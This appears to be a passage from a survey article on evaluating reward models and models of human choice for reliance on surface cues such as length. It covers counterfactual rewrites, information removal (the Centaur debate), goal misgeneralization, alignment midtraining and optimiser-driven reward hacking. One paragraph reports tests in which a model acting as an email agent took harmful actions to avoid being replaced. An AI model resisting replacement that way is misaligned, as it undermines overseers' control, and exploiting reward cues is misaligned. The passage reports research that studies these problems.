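The direction of the bias also varies. Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models discussed earlier on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words), and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

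| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only when the correct answer was longer. The newer models penalised the longer answer, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected. However, only the wordy answers had been rewritten, so this is a single-rewrite comparison. Some of the penalty may be for mistakes or clumsy wording introduced by the rewriter, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B.

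Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that LLM judges mostly respond to the information in an answer, which tends to increase with its length. They had GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly. The repetition result shows that length alone is not enough to win, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 ignores length, because repeating an entire answer is strange enough to put off any judge.

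The question "Does the model prefer longer answers?" is too vague to test, because a longer answer might contain more facts, more explanation of the same facts, or the same points in more words. Only a preference for the last kind clearly shows that the model relies on a surface cue.

### Edits that change the substance

A rewriter told to change only a response's length can also change its content and vocabulary. In an example about exercise from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short version lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and it uses more technical vocabulary. A reader might therefore prefer the long version for its extra advice, or dislike it for its jargon, rather than judge it on length.

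Shortening has the opposite problem, since an answer with no padding can become shorter only by losing content. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), suppressing length uniformly can remove informative material. A second rewrite does not solve this, because RATE's first assumption is violated when one rewrite adds facts and the other deletes them. The second rewrite also does not always restore the original. One of the Reddit answers listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o added an explanation when it lengthened the answer, and when it shortened the answer again, it still explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices.

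To test for length, it is better to make three versions of each answer: the original, one padded with sentences that only repeat its content, and one that adds about as many words of useful facts. If the model scores the padded version above the original, it is rewarding length or something that comes with padding. If it scores only the informative version above the original, its preference for length in natural texts is probably a preference for information. People should judge the same three versions, because some readers find a repeated point clearer.

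Some features don't apply to every text. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote one about clothes that were "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also often replied to answers that were questions instead of rewriting them. Evaluators should read a sample of the rewrites, correct the instructions and drop texts the feature doesn't apply to.

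Language models can do some of the checking. For *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a graduate-level reviewer read 100 edited texts that a language model had already approved. The edit had removed the intended feature in 98 of them, and the label was still correct in 94. Most of the errors were subtle changes in what one sentence implied about another.

Models are much worse at noticing small changes in meaning when the whole text has been reworded. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether four language models would approve small edits that altered a claim, such as changing "some streams" to "all streams". The models wrongly approved 47 of 301 edits when the rest of the passage was unchanged, but 166 of 310 when another model had rephrased it. RATE rephrases both versions, so a person should check whether they still make the same claims.

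Another option is to edit answers by fixed rules instead of rewriting them freely. In *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a program removes headings, bullets, repeated sentences and stock phrases, and shortens an answer only if it is substantially longer than its rival. The program discards the result unless it keeps at least 55% of the words in an ordinary answer, 75% in code or 85% in mathematics. In code and mathematics, it must also keep every number. These rules make unintended changes less likely, but word overlap is a crude check on meaning, since a 20-word sentence that loses the word "not" keeps 95% of its words.

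### What retraining on edited pairs shows

If a reward model relies on a cue because of its training pairs, adding pairs that contradict the cue, known as counterfactual data augmentation, should reduce that reliance. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then trained the four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with a few hundred ordinary pairs.

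The average gap between the models' skew and people's roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models now favoured the features about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
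| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Miscalibration dropped clearly only for vagueness and jargon. It worsened slightly for lists and sycophancy, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did. The researchers attribute the worsening to overcorrection.

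The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the response with jargon is always the worse one. A model can get every new pair right by learning to penalise jargon, which replaces one surface cue with its opposite. Adding jargon to the better response just as often would remove this shortcut.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid listing cues at all. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy, and has it rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. These pairs teach the reward model what to respond to. To teach it what to ignore, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

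$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. In principle, a model could learn to ignore style only when both answers are off topic.

The tests suggest that what the model learned carries over to relevant answers. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark, the reward model ranked the better of two answers first 81.2% of the time with ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. On reWordBench, which alters the same kind of material in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.1%. The most relevant test used 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was shorter by at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). These are conflict pairs for length, and accuracy on them rose from 65.3% to 83.1%. But when the alteration was appended code, Crome did 31 points worse than an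 earlier method for making reward models robust.

DynaCF uses edited answers as probes during training instead of adding them to the data. At each step, it compares the chosen response's lead over the rejected one before and after the edit. If removing bullet points cuts the lead from 1.0 to 0.4, the change is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. The weight falls further if the edit makes the chosen response lose, but it never drops below 0.1. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which its preference depends on presentation.

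Liu and colleagues tested this on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where style favours the incorrect response. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from worse than chance to no better than chance. When the researchers also trained the smaller model directly on the edited pairs, its average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, still above the 71.9% from ordinary training. Some edits may have removed content that made the chosen response better, in which case the original label no longer applied.

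In a separate project, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning five reward models on edited pairs raised their average accuracy on the same split by 2.0 points, while adjusting the final layer that turns each model's internal representation into a score raised it by 8.3. The researchers found the adjustment for each feature by first separating the changes common to all their rewrites, so that they would not count the model's reaction to rewritten text as a reaction to length or confidence.

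## Removing the information a reasoned choice needs

An information-removal test deletes or contradicts information that people needed to make their choices. For example, people who chose between kidney patients by life-years had to know how many years each patient would gain. An evaluator can delete these figures or swap them between the two patients. If a model predicts the choices just as well without the figures, it must be using something else. The idea comes from language research, where some models could judge whether a second sentence followed from a first when given only the second.

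But deletion alone can mislead. The table shows the accuracy of three invented models on the kidney data, measured against people's original choices. The fallback model chooses by life-years whenever it has them. Without them, it picks the younger patient, who usually gains more life-years.

| Model | Full description | Life-years deleted | Life-years swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 88.1% | 50% | 11.9% |
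| Life-years, with age as a fallback | 88.1% | 84.3% | 11.9% |
| Age only | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Once the life-years are deleted, the fallback model makes the same predictions as the age-only model, even though it ignored age when it had them. Good predictions from a description without the reason therefore show that a model can use a cue, but not that it used the cue when the reason was available. Swapping the life-years figures distinguishes the two models, because only the age-only model keeps its original predictions.

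### Centaur and its developers' tests

The fullest debate about such tests concerns Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 that some psychologists use in place of participants. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed its 160 training experiments into text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Each transcript covers one person's session and gives the instructions, followed by the options, choice and any feedback for each trial. The researchers then trained the 70-billion-parameter model to predict only the choices in the text.

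They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. They measured negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Specialised cognitive models, which psychologists design for one kind of task, averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

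Centaur also did well on tasks that differed from those in its training data. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar task, it scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. On a task with three sources of reward, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model. The training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. On logical reasoning, which the researchers deliberately left out of training, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

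The researchers also tested whether Centaur had learned something specific to people. In an earlier study, participants had tried to predict the moves of other players in four economic games. Some players were human, and others were artificial with matched statistics. Given the same task, Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time. People had shown the same pattern. If the matching covered how often each move occurred, a model that relied only on those frequencies should have predicted both kinds of player about equally well, so the gap is some evidence against the simplest kind of shortcut. But all these tests left the task description in the prompt, so they can't show whether Centaur needs it.

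### Predicting from earlier choices alone

A model can often guess a person's next choice from their earlier ones without considering the options, because many people tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by removing the task and keeping the choices. In one experiment, people had searched for the most rewarding of 30 options. Xie and Zhu deleted the aim, the reward rule and every result, leaving little more than a list of the options and the person's choices. In another, people had judged a quantity from several clues, and Xie and Zhu deleted the clues. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reproduces some of the prompts.

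Centaur still beat the specialised models. In other tasks, where Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than those models. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to the task. In two experiments, however, one about gambles and one about waiting for a larger reward, Centaur's developers had found that it matched the specialised models even without the earlier choices.

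Earlier choices can also carry information about the deleted task. Someone who keeps returning to the same option out of 30 has probably found that it gives high rewards, so the choices partly reveal the missing rewards. They also reveal personal habits. A model built to predict that person's next choice should use those habits, but they may distract a psychologist who wants to know why people choose as they do.

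*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on four tasks where it had predicted people's choices especially well. In one, people saw trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and had to learn which kinds to plant in each of two gardens. The researchers changed the prompts by deleting only the instructions, deleting everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said.

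Given only the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or when told to answer J, it beat them on all four and beat Llama on two. But on every task, its predictions were significantly worse with each altered prompt than with the full one. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions, though they acknowledge that it remains sensitive to context.

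The scores that Oh and Gobet list for the unaltered prompts (lower is better) show that the specialised models are easy to beat on these tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Specialised model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 30 options for rewards | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Judging a quantity from clues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Planting trees | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Learning several reward tasks at once | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

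The specialised model for planting trees does worse than guessing, and Llama beats all four specialised models without any training on these human choices. Centaur could therefore lose a lot of useful information and still beat them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out one reason the specialised models look weak. Psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately, but the comparison with Centaur tests them on people they were not fitted to.

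The order to answer J is also a doubtful test of a model that predicts people. The rest of the transcript shows a participant who presses other keys too, so a good predictor might predict that this person will ignore the order. Liu and Ding compared the predictions with choices people made under the original instructions. A fairer baseline would be the choices of people given the same strange order, since some of them would presumably obey it. Even so, the result is a warning to anyone who plans to use Centaur to try out new instructions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly objects that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when its instructions are absurd.

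Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks do not refute the wider research programme. But he thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

### Masking one kind of information at a time

Deleting the instructions may remove little that a model needs. When someone rejects a tree in the planting task, the feedback gives the points they would have earned by accepting it. This lets a reader work out both the aim of the game and what the key means.

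Oh and Gobet split each prompt into instructions, stimuli (what the person saw), feedback and choice history. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur, then removed information in steps. First, they deleted the instructions. Next, they replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points", keeping only a minimal statement of the possible answers. Finally, they removed the trials, leaving only that statement and the choices.

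They ran the test on 32 experiments. Five of these had no fixed number of possible answers, and so no score for guessing, which leaves 27 in the main analysis. For an experiment with $k$ possible answers, the share of predictive information that survives is

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{stripped}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. $R$ is 100% if nothing is lost and 0% if the model does no better than guessing. On average, it was 84% without instructions, −12% with the content masked and −26% with only the choices. The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, because they confidently predicted the wrong choices.

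Masking the content of stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, compared with 12.5% for the instructions and 11.7% for the layout of the trials. The paper's abstract describes the 75.7% as the share of learned information that masking destroyed, which understates the damage. Masking lowered $R$ by 96 percentage points. This was only 75.7% of the total loss because the models ended up below the guessing level, which brought the total loss to more than 100%.

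This is good evidence that the models use what participants saw and were told, and that neither choice history nor the layout is enough for their usual accuracy. History may still help, because only six of the 27 experiments fell below the guessing level, so in most of them the models could still predict something from a stripped prompt. Oh and Gobet accept that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential-choice tasks they examined.

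The strange wording may also cause part of the collapse. In two experiments, the models predicted better when the trials were deleted than when they contained placeholders, perhaps because the models treated "some points" as a real result. An evaluator can check for this by trying several kinds of placeholder, or by training another model on masked prompts so that the wording is familiar. That second model would show how much the remaining text can predict, but not what the original model used.

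The kidney example shows why the small loss from deleting instructions is ambiguous. If the fallback model gives the younger patient an 84.3% chance once the life-years are removed, its $R$ is 79%, even though it relied entirely on life-years before. Similarly, a model that keeps 84% without instructions may be reconstructing them from the rest of the prompt.

Oh and Gobet's averages come from eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and don't include Centaur, which has 70 billion. Some of these models predicted new participants in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did, so the results are relevant to the dispute. But equal accuracy doesn't show that Centaur uses the same information as these models.

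The researchers also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people had picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, people had chosen between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so the order carried information. Shuffling those trials did change the predictions. If a model were only continuing a pattern of choices, shuffling should affect its predictions similarly in both experiments, although one experiment of each kind is a small sample.

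The models' training was less useful outside the experiments it covered. In familiar experiments, the eight models' average scores fell between 0.509 and 0.537, where lower is better. In 18 new experiments, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models in each family generally did better. Fine-tuning improved all eight on the new experiments. On familiar experiments, all 14 models in the full study beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on the new ones. Centaur scored 0.82 on the new experiments, slightly worse than three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A model can therefore use the right information in familiar tasks and still predict poorly elsewhere, so evaluators also test models on new kinds of choice.

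### Letting the model make every choice

When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its prompt contains the person's earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues removed these by having Centaur play whole sessions itself, so its prompt contained only its own earlier choices and their results.

In some choice tasks, a model can predict most choices just by repeating the last one. Suppose someone picks option 1 for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks option 2 for the next 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat is right on 98 of the 99 trials that follow the first. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it never switches, so it misses the behavior the experiment was designed to study.

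The researchers tested Centaur on a task like this. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of simulated learners better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the task itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. Llama adapted more like the simulated learners.

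In the horizon task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this effect when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's total rewards and estimated exploration in this task were similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often Centaur chose the better option on each trial, which can differ from people's even when the total rewards match.

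Centaur was also worse than a specialised model at both predicting people's choices in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and taking the test itself. The test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires people to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur often kept applying a rule that no longer worked.

Centaur could play poorly even if its good predictions did not come from copying the last choice. Small errors can build up when a model continues from its own choices, whereas a prediction test gives it the person's real choices at each step. The results do show that accurate predictions do not guarantee realistic behaviour, so anyone who wants simulated participants has to test the simulations directly.

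### Scoring answers without the question

The most obvious information to remove from a reward model's input is the question that the response is meant to answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four mathematics reward models in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. These models estimate whether a solution is correct rather than which response people prefer, so the results are only indirect evidence about models of human values.

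A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's prompt, or swapped it for a question from another problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from eight.

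| Reward model | No selection | Question present | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained on final answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on individual steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question barely reduced the Skywork models' gains from selection, but those gains were only 2 to 3 points with the question, so they could not have fallen much. The Llama models provide a clearer test. Selection raised the first one's score by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it, so about 70% of the benefit remained.

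Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, and that the importance of understanding the problem has been overstated. The swapped questions suggest a more limited conclusion. With the wrong question, the Llama models' choices were slightly worse than no selection. If the models had ignored the question, swapping it would have made no difference. Changing the numbers in a question also changed one Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did.

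This resembles the fallback model in the kidney example, which works without life-years but uses them when they are available. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what the writer was trying to find, so a reader can often reconstruct the problem from it. All the solutions were also attempts at the same problem, so the reward model rarely needed the question to reject an irrelevant one. A harder test would include a flawless solution to a slightly different problem, which nobody could recognize as wrong without the question.

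### When a model keeps part of its accuracy

A model that makes the same predictions whether the information is present, missing or reversed is not using it. A large drop in accuracy when the information is deleted shows that the model does use it, unless the altered prompt merely confused the model. Most of the results above fall between these two cases. People's choices are partly predictable from habit, so a model will keep some of its accuracy without the task information whether it learned both the task and the habit or only the habit.

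To interpret a partial drop, an evaluator can give people the same stripped items. If the kidney descriptions leave out life-years, people may infer them from age and favour the younger patient. A model that does the same may be making a reasonable guess. The evaluator should then restore the life-years and give the older patient the larger gain. If people switch to the older patient but the model doesn't, the model is still using age even though it no longer needs to guess.

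## Testing the model on choices unlike those it was trained on

An out-of-distribution test uses choices of a kind that did not occur in the training data. A model might choose by life-years in every kidney pair an evaluator writes and still ignore them when the choice is about heart surgery. A new setting breaks many of the training data's correlations at once, so it can also expose cues the evaluator had not thought to test. But a poor score is hard to interpret on its own. For example, models like Centaur predicted people's behavior less well in new experiments, but that result does not show what the models had learned instead. The evaluator has to work out beforehand how the model would choose if each explanation were true.

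### Choosing a new setting

Suppose the younger kidney patient gained more life-years in every training pair. The model may have learned to choose the patient who gains more life-years, or simply the younger one. It may also have learned a cruder rule, such as choosing the option whose description has the larger number of life-years, whether the patient gains or loses them. The table shows what these three rules predict for four new choices, along with hypothetical human answers.

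| New choice | Life-years | Youth | Larger number | People's answers | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart operation would give a 70-year-old 15 more years or a 40-year-old 5 | 70-year-old | 40-year-old | 70-year-old | 84% chose the 70-year-old | Yes |
| A vaccine would give a 20-year-old 30 more years or a 60-year-old 10 | 20-year-old | 20-year-old | 20-year-old | 95% chose the 20-year-old | No, the rules agree |
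| One drug would shorten a patient's life by 2 years, another by 8 | 2-year drug | No preference | 8-year drug | 98% chose the 2-year drug | Yes |
| A vet could give an old tortoise 30 more years or a puppy 10 | Tortoise | Puppy | Tortoise | 52% chose the tortoise | No, people are divided |

The heart operation separates youth from the other two rules, and the choice of drug separates life-years from the larger number. The evaluator needs both, since neither choice rules out every wrong explanation. The vet's choice would separate youth from life-years, but it has no clear right answer, because people who decide by life-years for human patients may care about something else in pets. Without people's answers to the vet's choice, an evaluator might fault a model for dropping a rule that people drop too.

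### The coin and the end of the level

The classic example of such a test comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so there was no way to tell from the rewards which one was the goal.

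Varying the coin's position in training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins placed anywhere.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way did not seek out the coin and mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its path. It still got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, so an evaluator who looked only at the success rate might have missed the failure. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the wrong rule would produce the right answer by accident.

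### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a similar ambiguity into a language model's training data. In the training conversations, an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or only from a taste in cheese.

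The researchers wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They generated a large set of documents from each version and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. The published *Model Spec Midtraining* collection includes a review, supposedly by Llama, of an organic Monterey Jack from a family-owned creamery in California. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

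The two explanations predict different choices on topics other than cheese, so the researchers tested the models on those topics. The model trained on text about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The one trained on text about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers trained each version with four random seeds.

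They also trained models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended value less in new areas than models that were also trained on the conversations. In another check, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team found that the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that having the two appear together was not enough.

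The two models learned from identical cheese preferences, so these preferences cannot explain why the models differ. The preferences were consistent with more than one value, like the choices in the kidney data, where youth and life-years always went together. The documents determined which value each model learned.

### Separating the choices from the documents

A model that reads thousands of pro-American documents might become more pro-American whether or not it also learns to like cream cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked for this when they repeated the experiment on six models. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the trait, $D$ stands for the documents and $C$ for the cheese conversations, the quantity they calculated is

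$$\big[T(D, C) - T(\text{no } D, C)\big] - \big[T(\text{D}, \text{no } C) - T(\text{no } D, \text{no } C)\big]$$

Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 50% to 60% in models without cheese training, and from 52% to 75% in models with it. The result is the difference between the two increases, 23 − 10, or 13 percentage points. A positive number means the documents have more effect on a model that also learns the cheese preferences. The table gives the actual results as fractions, with 95% confidence intervals.

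| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

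Seven of the 12 intervals exclude zero. Llama, which Li and colleagues had used, showed the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so part of the inconsistency may be noise.

These results weaken the claim that documents reliably change what a model learns from ambiguous choices. The choices are still compatible with either value, however a model came to hold it.

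The same comparison helps test a model trained on human choices. The evaluator should also give the new items to a copy of the model from before that training. If that copy already gives the heart operation to the 70-year-old, the trained model's correct answer is not evidence that it learned about life-years from the kidney choices.

### A few decisive examples

Baines and colleagues also built a task closer to the kidney example, set in an invented world so that models could not rely on what they already knew. The model assigns crews to trading voyages and can follow either of two rules. One is to choose the cheapest crew. The other, called the Charter, is to choose the crew with the fewest voyages that year from those with enough skill, with further tie-breakers. Cost is not part of the Charter, so the researchers could make the rules agree or conflict just by changing the prices.

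The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow one of the two rules. They then trained each copy on the task, using 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew. In test cases where the rules pick different crews, the copy trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

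The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with conflict cases in which the assistant followed the opposite rule. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The 164 conflict cases had more effect than 190 million tokens of training on documents. This is encouraging for developers who can collect even a few conflict pairs, although real human choices are noisier than these examples.

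Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. The two Charter models described and endorsed the Charter about equally often, although only one had been trained on the 2% of conflicting examples.

As the Charter's preferred crew became more expensive, the model trained only on ambiguous examples kept following the Charter, while the model trained with 2% conflicting examples followed it less and less. Evaluators can run the same test with kidney patients by widening the age gap while keeping the difference in life-years fixed. This shows whether the model trades the value off against the cue or always puts one of them first.

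Later training can also change a model's test results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. An evaluator should therefore test the final model, even if an earlier version passed.

### Values in longer and harder tasks

Tests of preferences in art and transport still use short questions and short answers. Li and colleagues also tested settings much less like the training data. They trained models on single exchanges about topics such as how an AI should regard its own replacement, then made each model a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. After training on both documents and conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another.

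Google DeepMind researchers adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on single requests for difficult advice, then ran four tests, each designed to differ from those requests in at least one way. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions and kept pressing it to confirm them. Two others gave it tools and a reason to misuse them. In the last, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait the researchers had specified. Training on conversations improved results on all four tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them.

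Unlike the cheese experiment, these tests did not set one value against another, so good results show that the desired behaviour carried over to new settings, but not which reason produced it. The researchers also found that Gemini had picked up superficial habits from the training conversations. When they tried to teach an early version to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began asking even about "What is 1+1?"

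A less obvious habit was opening by validating the user's feelings, as many of the training answers did. When the researchers removed these answers and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed. A test in a new setting can therefore fail to reveal a surface pattern if the score doesn't depend on that pattern.

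### Letting an optimiser find the conflicts

Evaluators can only write tests for the conflicts between value and cue that they think of, but optimisation can find others automatically. A program searches for the options that a learned reward scores highest, and nothing restricts it to the range of the training data, where value and cue usually agree. If the reward gives credit for the cue, the program can raise the score by increasing the cue far beyond that range, even if the result serves the value less well.

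In an early demonstration, Tien and colleagues simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target, a robot that feeds a person with a spoon and a robot that scratches an itch. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward and fitted a learned reward to them. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the true reward | Success after training on the learned reward |
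|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. Leaving out the other parts of the task, the value and the cue are roughly

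$$\text{value} = -|d|, \qquad \text{cue} = -d$$

The value and the cue are identical as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth. Both equal −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front and 0 when it is at the mouth. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the value is −10 but the cue is +10. The learned reward was based on the cue, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

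The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The held-out comparisons had not revealed this problem, because in them the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speed, the arm did far better, although accuracy on held-out comparisons improved only slightly.

The simulation had a known true reward, which made the failures easy to score. Without one, people have to judge the behaviour that the optimiser finds, and their judgements can also become new training data. Tien and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of possible behaviour and asking questions in repeated rounds, so that people compare the cases the learned reward gets wrong.

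### Picking the best of many responses

Best-of-many selection is a search method that takes less compute because it needs no further training. A chat model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

A small calculation shows why this makes a cue easier to see. Suppose each response has a quality $q$ and a cue $c$, such as a confident tone. The two are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is $q + 0.5c$. On average, the cue in the best of $n$ responses is

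$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{best of } n] = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}}\, m_n$$

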